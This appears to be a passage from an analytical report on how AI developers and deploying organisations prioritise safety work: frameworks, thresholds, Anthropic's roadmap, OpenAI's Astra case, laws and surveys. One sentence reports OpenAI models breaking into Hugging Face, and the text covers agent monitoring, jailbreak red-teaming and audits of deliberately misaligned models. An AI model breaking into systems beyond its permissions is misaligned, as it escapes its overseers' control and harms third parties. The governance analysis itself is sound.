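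Incentives can keep an owner working on a dull job. Some practitioners had good documentation among their performance targets, and they kept documenting even though it took a lot of work. Regulation was also an effective argument for getting executives' support, especially at companies with an established legal or compliance department, perhaps partly because such a department can own the measure from the start.

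Startups had more trouble than large companies. Their staff often understood why they should test a model for bias, but the pressure to survive left little time for it. Startups probably lack resources more often than authority. The same engineer may control the filter, the logs and the release, which in theory should make shared measures easier, but that engineer is also busy with everything else. Deng and colleagues leave open how such companies should assign ownership.

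### Developers, deployers and outside testers

Ownership is harder to settle between companies because they have no common boss. One engineer interviewed by Widder and Nafus used existing open source parts to build demonstrations of machine translation. The engineer didn't take full responsibility for those parts, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system. Others, whether they worked close to the final user or far away, similarly agreed that harm was possible but thought that preventing it was someone else's job.

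The developers of a general tool can't foresee every use of it, and people who work closer to its users have more control over how it is used. But the developers can still make some harms less likely. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work.

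*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) connects this to the older "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a system that they can easily shift blame or lose track of it. The same thing can happen with safety measures before any harm occurs. For example, a bank might build an agent on a developer's model. The developer assumes the bank will monitor what the agent does with customers' accounts, and the bank assumes the developer has tested the model for this kind of work. An outside tester, who examined the model before release and without the bank's tools, assumes the other two will deal with anything the tests didn't cover. Each assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested the agent the bank uses.

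*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a deployer such as the bank may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when parts from different suppliers work together. Better disclosure would help with confidential information, but someone has to test the whole system to find risks that nobody has discovered. The bank is probably the best candidate because it's the only one with all the parts, but it may need the developer's help to understand the results.

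Deng and colleagues describe the same difficulty. Developers of general-purpose models may have no access to data about real users, and the companies that build on those models may know little about how the models were designed. A company that wants to check its system for bias may need sensitive data that another company holds.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The developer would be responsible for how easily someone can jailbreak the model, and the bank for how much money the agent can move without approval. This seems fairer than holding one company responsible for everything. But unless the companies agree on the division in advance, it will mostly help to assign blame after something goes wrong.

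Outside testers can find problems that both companies missed, but they rarely have the authority to make anyone fix them. Deng and colleagues point out that a tester isn't truly independent if the company pays for the assessment and controls its terms. The work of testing is also divided between organizations. For example, a developer may assume that a supplier has secured a test environment when the supplier has misconfigured it.

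Anthropic has tried to make outside review of its risk reports more independent. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. But by the time they comment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report. The review may therefore influence the next decision more than the current one, though Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews earlier in future.

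### A central safety team or safety staff in product teams

A company can put its safety specialists in a central team or spread them among the product teams. The two interview studies and the review do not compare these arrangements directly, so the evidence is indirect.

The rollout of Anthropic's filter is probably the best argument for central coordination. The filter had to work on every platform, and six product teams, each with its own safety engineer, might have built six filters of different strengths. Rakova and colleagues' finding about seniority also supports central coordination. A junior safety engineer who disagrees with a product lead may lose the argument, while the head of a central team can take the disagreement to the executives.

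Central teams are easier to ignore, though. They often have to wait for access to a product, and many have too few people to follow every project. They may also not know enough about a product to ask the right questions. Widder and Nafus describe a client that asked for a computer vision system for "object tracking". A developer who watched the client's videos realized that the system would track garment workers who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. and would record a worker on a break as doing nothing. A central reviewer who read only the project's description could easily have approved it.

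That developer's team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest, rather than formally refusing it. The team knew enough to see the problem, but apparently didn't have the authority to turn the client down, or at least didn't feel that it had. A safety specialist on the team might have had the same difficulty.

Deng and colleagues find that responsible AI work lasts longer when it is part of normal procedures, such as product reviews and pre-launch checks. This only somewhat favors putting specialists in product teams, because a central team can also take part in a launch review. In the example with six teams, a safety engineer inside each team could start on the filter without waiting for anyone. That advantage disappears if the product lead can move the engineer to other work before a deadline.

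A central team with real authority seems better for measures that are only as strong as their weakest part, such as the filter or the protection of a model's weights. Specialists in product teams seem better for measures that depend on knowing the product, such as deciding which of an agent's actions should raise an alarm. Logging needs both, because all the company's logs have to use one format and someone on each team has to know which events to record. If the specialists report to the head of safety, a product lead can't reassign them as easily, but they then have two bosses who may want different things.

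When a company breaks up a central team, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has moved the work or abandoned it. OpenAI said other research groups would take over the Superalignment team's work. To check this, an outsider would need to know who in those groups became responsible for it, what they could decide, and how many people and chips they got.

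## How published safety frameworks set an order

A published safety framework names safeguards that a company promises to have before it takes a certain step, such as releasing a model. This gives outsiders more to check if the company breaks up a safety team, when they often can't tell what happened to the team's work. The promise can also change priorities inside the company, since everyone who wants the release now needs the safeguard.

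### Test, compare, protect or wait

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the company will put certain safeguards in place before it goes further. There are four steps:

1. The company tests a new model, for example by measuring how much it helps a novice plan a biological weapon.
2. It compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.
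3. If the model has crossed the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, it applies the matching safeguards.
4. If those safeguards aren't ready, it waits.

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the company could store or deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were already working and another round of tests had found no need for even stronger ones. The rule covered storage as well as deployment, presumably because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model.

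A threshold gives a safeguard a due date. Suppose one team has three jobs. A filter takes 6 weeks, and the company expects a model to reach the filter's threshold in week 12. Logs take 10 weeks, and the company expects a model to reach their threshold in week 20. General security hardening takes 8 weeks and isn't tied to a threshold. From week 12, each week without the filter adds 3 units of expected harm. Each week without logs adds 4 units from week 20, and each week without hardening adds 8 from the start.

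| Order | Filter ready | Logs ready | Hardening ready | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, logs, hardening | week 6 | week 16 | week 24 | 0 + 0 + 192 = 192 |
| Filter, hardening, logs | week 6 | week 24 | week 14 | 0 + 16 + 112 = 128 |
| Hardening, filter, logs | week 14 | week 24 | week 8 | 6 + 16 + 64 = 86 |

The first order meets both due dates but allows the most harm. A team that works on whatever is due soonest will choose it, because hardening has no due date. The last order allows the least harm but misses both dates, so a company that kept its promises would have to hold a model back for two weeks and later for four, which product leads would probably not accept.

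The example favors hardening. If going without the filter did more than 24 units of harm a week, which is quite possible for a filter against biological weapons, the filter should come first. Hardening should still come before the logs.

### Conditions at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attach their conditions to different steps. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (in effect from July 2026), OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. A safety case is a written argument that a model's risks are acceptably low.

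| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A published risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Safeguards, if the model is at the Critical level | Review of a safety case before large-scale use, if the model could greatly speed up AI research |
| Public release | For models that could help with biological weapons, protections at least as strong as those of May 2025 | Safeguards, if the model is at the High or Critical level | Review of a safety case, if the model has reached a critical capability level |
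| Further training | No fixed condition, except in two scenarios about competitors | Safeguards during development, if the model is at the Critical level | Recommended security levels for the weights, but no promise to pause |

All three frameworks are strictest about public release. For internal deployment, Anthropic's analysis can come after the model is in use, while Google DeepMind's review comes before use but covers only one kind of risk.

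Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still cited version 3.4 on November 12. OpenAI may soon replace its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was working on a new one.

OpenAI's High level covers models that could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, and its Critical level covers models that could make new kinds possible. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes what happened when a model came close to the Critical level.

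On August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it hadn't released yet, had reached the Critical level. The next day it announced isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger protection for the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It also said it was now monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing. By September 1 it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it officially classified the model as Critical, a first for the company.

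So a threshold can lead a company to implement hidden and expensive measures sooner. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. Only months earlier, OpenAI's executives had told employees who asked for better monitoring that the tests had to move quickly. But the company was also under pressure because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it might have added the monitoring for that reason alone.

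The Astra case also shows a weakness in the if-then design. A company tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and by then the model exists and staff may be using it. Some work on Astra had evidently gone ahead without the controls that a Critical model needs.

Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin. It called for tests that would give warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective computing power needed to reach a threshold. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this margin and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It then dropped the sixfold figure from the policy.

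Another weakness is that frameworks can be vague about how good the safeguards have to be. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the 2025 version for its more sensible structure and for covering misaligned models inside the company. But the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, so the critic concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A team with a deadline can meet a vague condition with a weak safeguard, which is then implemented early but does little.

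### The third level of safeguards at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case of a framework changing the order of work. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 combined strong filters with strong security.

The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. According to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, even after a large randomized trial. If its policy had required proof of danger rather than doubt about safety, the company might still not have built the safeguards.

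This worked well for the filter. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, which also helped many departments coordinate. The effect on security was more mixed.

Much of the security effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. This works because the weights of a large model take up a lot of space. Copying a terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, it takes more than nine days, which gives the security team a chance to notice. (These figures are only an illustration. Anthropic hasn't published its own.)

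A limit like this does little to protect small secrets, such as a document describing a new training method, or to stop an intruder from tampering with a model, which doesn't require taking anything out. Defending against these threats takes many small improvements across the company, the "unsexy" work that Karnofsky fears Anthropic neglected. As in the scheduling example, that work had no threshold of its own. Still, Karnofsky thinks the limit was a reasonable bet and credits the policy with building up the company's security capacity faster.

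On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that the main danger, large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, was more likely to come from a jailbreak that works on any question than from theft.

That weakest-link argument is fair, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistaken requirement or weakening one it is about to fail.

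### A level out of reach

The next level, which Anthropic had never fully defined, was much harder to meet. Staff generally understood that models above the next thresholds would need protection from government-backed hackers. RAND, a research organization, ranks the security of model weights on a five-level scale. Its fourth level should stop most attacks by capable states, and RAND considers the fifth currently impossible, at least without help from national security agencies.

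In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. The company could bet on measures that were unlikely to succeed, or improve its security gradually and hope the thresholds were further off than they looked.

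A forcing function is a public goal or condition that makes an organization do work it would otherwise postpone. Karnofsky concludes that it works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. If extra effort raises the chance of meeting a target from 50 to 80 percent, a manager can justify taking engineers off other work. If it raises the chance from 0 to 1 percent, the manager probably won't move them, however important the target is.

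People also have a reason to conclude that an impossible target doesn't apply yet. Karnofsky felt this pressure, and deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold left room for judgment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, a new version of its policy removed the threshold.

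A threshold can't reliably set the order of work when the people who would be worse off for crossing it also decide, on subjective evidence, whether they have crossed it. The February decision may still have been right, and Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that kind.

### Version 3.0 and its critics

Anthropic released the rewritten policy, version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Karnofsky's diagnosis was that the old table of thresholds had been doing three jobs at once, and the new policy separates them:

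- Recommendations for the whole industry describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risks low everywhere.
- Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are.
- A public roadmap sets goals for the company's own safety work.

The new policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low. Two very demanding measures are now only recommendations for the industry: security against the most capable states, and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its most powerful models.

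Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while the rest carry on, it loses its influence and the least careful companies set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

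Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the change for GovAI. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

Williams and Freund grew more positive as they compared Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper but used an escape clause, which let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. That would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that it wouldn't pause alone, which they think was the best option.

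They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap. That would have been especially useful for setting the order of work, because a goal with ten engineers reserved for it is much harder to postpone than one with only a date.

Harsher critics think the episode shows that companies can't bind themselves. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie. It argues that this is worrying, because the strictest commitment in the field still didn't last once it became a disadvantage. It also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month.

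Critics argue that a promise in a safety framework changes the order of a company's work only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Because the company can rewrite its own promise at any time with only some embarrassment, they expect it to keep its word on cheap measures, which it might have carried out anyway, and to abandon the expensive ones, where the promise was most needed.

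Karnofsky replies that the old policy worked because its goals were public and had the leaders' support, never because of the threat of a pause. He argues that a roadmap can work the same way, and that missing its goals can still embarrass the company and show up in performance reviews.

The filter partly supports Karnofsky's view. Anthropic built it under a promise the company could have revised, even though the filter was expensive and needed work from many departments. But that promise was tied to a model launch, unlike most roadmap goals. The critics seem right about the most demanding measures, since Anthropic changed its policy when security against state attackers would have meant stopping.

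### What happened to the roadmap goals

The roadmap goals show how Anthropic's priorities changed over eight months. The table combines the log in Anthropic's roadmap with its archive of old goals. Most of the goals date from February 19, 2026.

| Goal | Original target | What happened by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start "moonshot" projects on extreme security | April 1, 2026 | Started two |
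| Prototype of work under extreme security, first phase | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" without the physical security |
| Prototype that verifies which model produced an answer | September 30, 2026 | Completed |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as fulfilled on July 8 |
| Systematic checks on the values and behavior of Claude | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
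| Internal red-teaming that beats outside bug hunters | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Central logs of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Broad hardening of security | July 1, 2027 | Still open, with new goals added |

In May, Anthropic postponed the extreme-security prototype because it expected that moving the staff to broad hardening would improve safety more, even though it wouldn't finish the hardening within the next few months.

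This is probably the best evidence for the more flexible policy. Under the old thresholds, it would have been hard to postpone work on protecting the weights from states in favor of a long list of small repairs. Under the roadmap, a company that changed its mind about the benefits could change the order and publish its reasons. The roadmap also says Anthropic will try not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them, and Anthropic gave a different reason here. But the deadline was only ten days away, and nobody outside can check whether the prototype was also running late.

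Work dropped from one goal can return under another, as happened with the prototype's physical security. The original plan included physical controls to match the isolated networks. In October, Anthropic reported that it had focused on measuring lost productivity and had set those controls aside for other work. The same day, it added the physical security of data centers to its hardening goal because it was building more of its own data centers. As a result, a measure that was due in September as a small simulation is now due in July 2027 in a larger form.

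Anthropic did much better on its red-teaming goal. In February, it had only moderate confidence that it could outdo the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program at finding jailbreaks. It then built an automated system and compared it with the bounty participants on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of the filter. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

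Those are impressive results, although Anthropic set and graded the test. They don't prove that the public date caused the work, since a better jailbreak finder is useful to the filter team anyway. The test also covered only filters against biological weapons, so we can learn little from it about how well the company can attack its other safeguards.

As part of its goal on Claude's values, Anthropic had promised to thoroughly challenge its own alignment arguments, for instance by checking whether its audits could catch models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. It did some of this, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It also tried a regular review of training data, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely.

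Anthropic's alignment goal passed its October 1 date with one part unfinished, and 18 days later the company retired it without setting a new one. Stopping a check that finds nothing new seems sensible, but the current roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy and none for alignment. Anthropic notes the retirement there and says that, at a minimum, it plans to keep its public description of Claude's values up to date.

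### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. Version 3.4 of its policy has three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
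| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match those competitors' overall safety, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay apply when a developer has a comfortable lead or when everyone in the race is careful, but not in a close race with a careless or secretive competitor, which is the situation people worry about most.

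The second promise is especially easy to avoid, because it applies only if every relevant competitor shows convincingly that it is safe. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 70 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

The third promise could have more effect on everyday priorities, since it applies to any model and requires only effort. If OpenAI can monitor every agent during training and testing, Anthropic has a reason to give its own monitoring higher priority. People could disagree about whether 20 percent of its computing power counts as a similar cost. The promise also works only for measures that Anthropic can find out about, so it again favors visible ones.

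OpenAI may change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, such a release could let OpenAI finish a safeguard after launch instead of before it.

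Anthropic's old escape clause worked in a similar way. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from a lower standard that it can raise if they are careful. In a race with one careless competitor, the two designs may lead to the same result.

Competition can also spread good practices without any clause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that candidates would know about, but probably not for practices like how a company stores its logs, which are unlikely to affect where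 a researcher chooses to work.

### The threshold arrives

The new policy faced its first serious test in November 2026. Either of two developments would meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

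The policy defines doubling the pace of AI progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, it would improve 9² = 81-fold in a year at twice the pace. Anthropic has to observe or expect double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI.

In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress, compared with 81-fold at a factor of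 two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a financial filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

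The policy lists what Anthropic will do at this threshold, and the roadmap shows Anthropic's progress. Anthropic had finished the red-teaming goal and most of the work on extreme security. The central logs of AI development, which would help people notice if an automated research process went wrong, weren't due for another seven weeks. In the roadmap, Anthropic had called early 2027 the soonest plausible date for such automation and expected to have met most of its goals by then.

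Under the original design, Anthropic would have had to wait if a safeguard was missing. The current policy sets no deadline for completing the measures once the threshold is reached and doesn't require a delay in the meantime. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a comfortable lead probably doesn't apply either, since it would need clear evidence that competitors such as OpenAI and Google weren't close. However, Anthropic used a forecast to declare the threshold reached, so the logs could still be ready before the most dangerous models are.

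The announcement also tests Karnofsky's belief that companies describe risks more honestly when a high estimate doesn't automatically stop them. Anthropic admitted to such acceleration within nine months of replacing the rules under which that admission could have forced a pause. This is consistent with Karnofsky's belief, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and companies that hide important risks from investors can face legal penalties. METR thought the public version of the August report, which Anthropic wrote under the same new policy, had understated the acceleration.

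A company can still slow down without a rule requiring it. Lotz (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Amodei had disclosed a training delay. Version 3.4 explicitly leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks best. But the team that builds the logs can't plan around a pause that depends on the chief executive's judgment. Under a fixed rule, the team would know in advance that the next model had to wait for its work.

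### What the law requires first

Governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Before or at release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
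| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Tell the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Judge the risks acceptable and send regulators a report on the model | Tell regulators within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The two American state laws mainly raise the priority of paperwork and incident reporting. A large developer in California needs a way to recognize a serious incident quickly, whatever else it has postponed. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, which sets a recurring deadline for assessing risks that outsiders can't easily see. But neither law requires a company to build a filter before it strengthens its security.

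The European code is the closest of the three to an enforceable if-then commitment, although each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies that sign it agree to set those criteria in advance and to go ahead with a model only if they judge that it meets them. The code also lists security measures, such as background checks on people who could access the weights.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This partly answers critics who say a company's promise can't bind it to an order of safety measures, since breaking that promise can now be illegal. The company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

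But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that a state can enforce. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework for laws like SB 53 separate from its main policy. OpenAI (2026) published a compliance framework in May too, and described its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Companies may have good reasons to separate the two, because a legal document needs precise definitions and a research plan needs room to change. Still, the more ambitious measures tend to end up in the document with less legal force.

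Karnofsky claims that, at least in the present political climate, it is much easier for the law to require what AI companies already do than what none of them do. The history of recent state AI bills mostly supports this. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which requires frameworks and reports that the leading companies were largely publishing already. New York's bill also started with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but its final version was much closer to California's law.

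Still, some of the law's demands went beyond what companies were already doing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks as the European code: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion when it rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so the code apparently led the company to bring it back. The code also lists insiders among the people security should stop. Two months earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own security standard.

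Lobbying could also explain this history. Companies lobby against rules that would cost them a lot and tolerate rules that require what they already do, so lawmakers may be responding more to the companies' opposition than to proof that a measure is practical. If so, voluntary adoption helps a measure become law mainly by giving the company less reason to fight it.

A measure that one company adopts early can become a requirement for the others. Anthropic seems to be counting on this. It committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and then gave itself until December 15, 2026, to publish a proposal on how governments could support them. For the same reason, a more reluctant company could delay a measure if it suspects that showing the measure is practical will make it compulsory.

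## How companies that deploy AI order their measures

Most companies that use AI don't train models, so they will never publish a safety framework. A bank or hospital that builds on a developer's model chooses from a different list of measures.

### What a deployer can control

A deployer decides who may use the system, what the system may do, which outputs a person checks, and whether to use AI for a job at all. The deployer can't retrain the model to correct a certain kind of mistake. It relies on the supplier's filters without seeing how they work, and it may learn about a weakness only when the supplier announces it.

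Suppose a hospital worries that a model will recommend wrong doses. It can limit the model to drafting letters, which may take an afternoon, or have a pharmacist approve every dose, which may take months of hiring and training. Smith's rule, which ranks measures by the harm they prevent per week of work, will usually put limits like the first one early because they take so little time. But doctors who wanted the model's help with doses are likely to oppose the limit.

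For deployers, too, some measures depend on others. A company needs an inventory of its AI systems before it can apply most restrictions and tests, just as an inventory of computers comes first on CIS's list. The AI inventory goes out of date whenever a team signs up for a new tool or a supplier adds AI to an existing one.

### What surveys report

ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, published the results of its worldwide poll in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* covers a survey by Schellman, a firm that sells audits, of more than 500 leaders at US companies. IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) covers inventories. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close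 Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) has figures on hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, for example to estimate which patients were likely to get worse.

| Measure | Share that has it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy that staff have been told about | 64% | CPA Practice Advisor |
| Register of approved AI tools | 60% | IANS Research |
| Incident procedures for AI | 44% | CPA Practice Advisor |
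| Formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% | ISACA |
| AI training for all employees | 33% | ISACA |
| Regular audit of the AI inventory | 23% | IANS Research |
| Hospitals: evaluation for accuracy | 82% | American Hospital Association |
| Hospitals: monitoring after launch | 79% | American Hospital Association |

Outside hospitals, organizations are more likely to have documents than measures that need continuing work. ISACA also found that only 12 percent of respondents work for an organization that has a documented process for shutting down an AI system and tests it regularly. More than half didn't know how long a shutdown would take. Enterprise DNA describes a similar gap in a survey of 500 people who work on compliance, in which 55 percent had policies, training and review steps, but only 19 percent had the logging and detection to prove that these worked. That survey is weaker evidence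 because the company behind it, Arctera, sells compliance software.

Hospitals may do better at monitoring because the survey covered AI that makes predictions, such as which patients will get worse. Staff can check those predictions a few days later, but it's much harder to check whether a chatbot gave good advice.

Respondents may also overrate their own organizations. In Schellman's survey, 74 percent thought they could pass an audit of their AI compliance, but only 27 percent described their governance program as fully mature. The research firm Fifth Quadrant's yearly index of responsible AI in Australia found in 2025 that 58 percent of organizations were confident in their human oversight, but 23 percent had fully implemented it. Vague questions make this worse. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found that 77 percent of organizations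 were "working on AI governance", which could mean anything from holding a first meeting to having a finished program.

The table gives adoption rates at one date, so it can't show whether companies adopted policies first and audits last. For example, 64 percent had an acceptable use policy and 44 percent had incident procedures. Every company with incident procedures may also have had a policy, or as few as 8 percent of companies may have had both (64 + 44 − 100), leaving 36 percent with incident procedures and no policy. A company with both could have written them in either order.

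Repeated surveys give a little evidence about which measures companies adopt first. According to ISACA, the share of organizations with a formal policy rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38 percent in 2026, and the share that trained all employees rose from 22 to 33 percent. Policies were more common than training in both years. Companies may have written a policy first and trained their staff later, but the figures could look the same if some companies wrote policies and others trained staff. To tell which happened, researchers would have to survey the same organizations each year and ask when they adopted each measure.

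Results from repeated surveys are also comparable only if the question stays the same. MedTech Dive reported that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy on their own data in 2023. The 82 percent figure for 2024 probably counts something different, so the increase may not reflect fast progress. A hospital that accepts its supplier's accuracy figures doesn't know how the model performs on its own patients, and only the hospital can easily test that.

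Survey questions about plans come closer to showing the order in which organizations adopt measures. In Fifth Quadrant's *AI Governance*, which reports the Australian index for 2026, 34 percent of organizations planned to start monitoring whether their models get worse over time, and 25 percent planned to add oversight of autonomous systems. These measures would come after the ones the organizations already have. The next edition could show how many carried out their plans.

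### Where the standards leave the order open

The best-known American guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups the work into four functions. A company sets policies and assigns responsibility ("govern") and works out what a system is for and what could go wrong ("map"). It then tests and tracks those risks ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage"), which can include not using the system.

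NIST expects most users to start with governing and mapping, but lets them perform the functions in any order and warns against treating the framework as a checklist. It advises companies to measure the most significant risks first, and to choose which to treat first based on likelihood, impact and available resources. This is similar to ranking measures by r/t, but without numbers.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. Some of the requirements follow a set order. A company has to assess its risks before it chooses controls, then compare its choices with the standard's list and justify anything it leaves out. Later it audits itself, and its managers review the results. However, the introduction says that the order in which the requirements appear is not meant as an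 order of implementation.

A hospital could follow both standards and still not know whether to spend next month on training or on an incident plan. Professional bodies give more specific advice about what to do first. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends starting with an inventory and clear ownership. ISACA recommends first putting someone in charge of coordinating the work, then setting up practical safeguards such as approved uses, logging and tested shutdown procedures, and then making AI part of existing security work.

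Many organizations don't seem to have taken the first of these steps. When ISACA (2026) asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28 percent named the board or executives, but 20 percent didn't know.

### Pressure from outside

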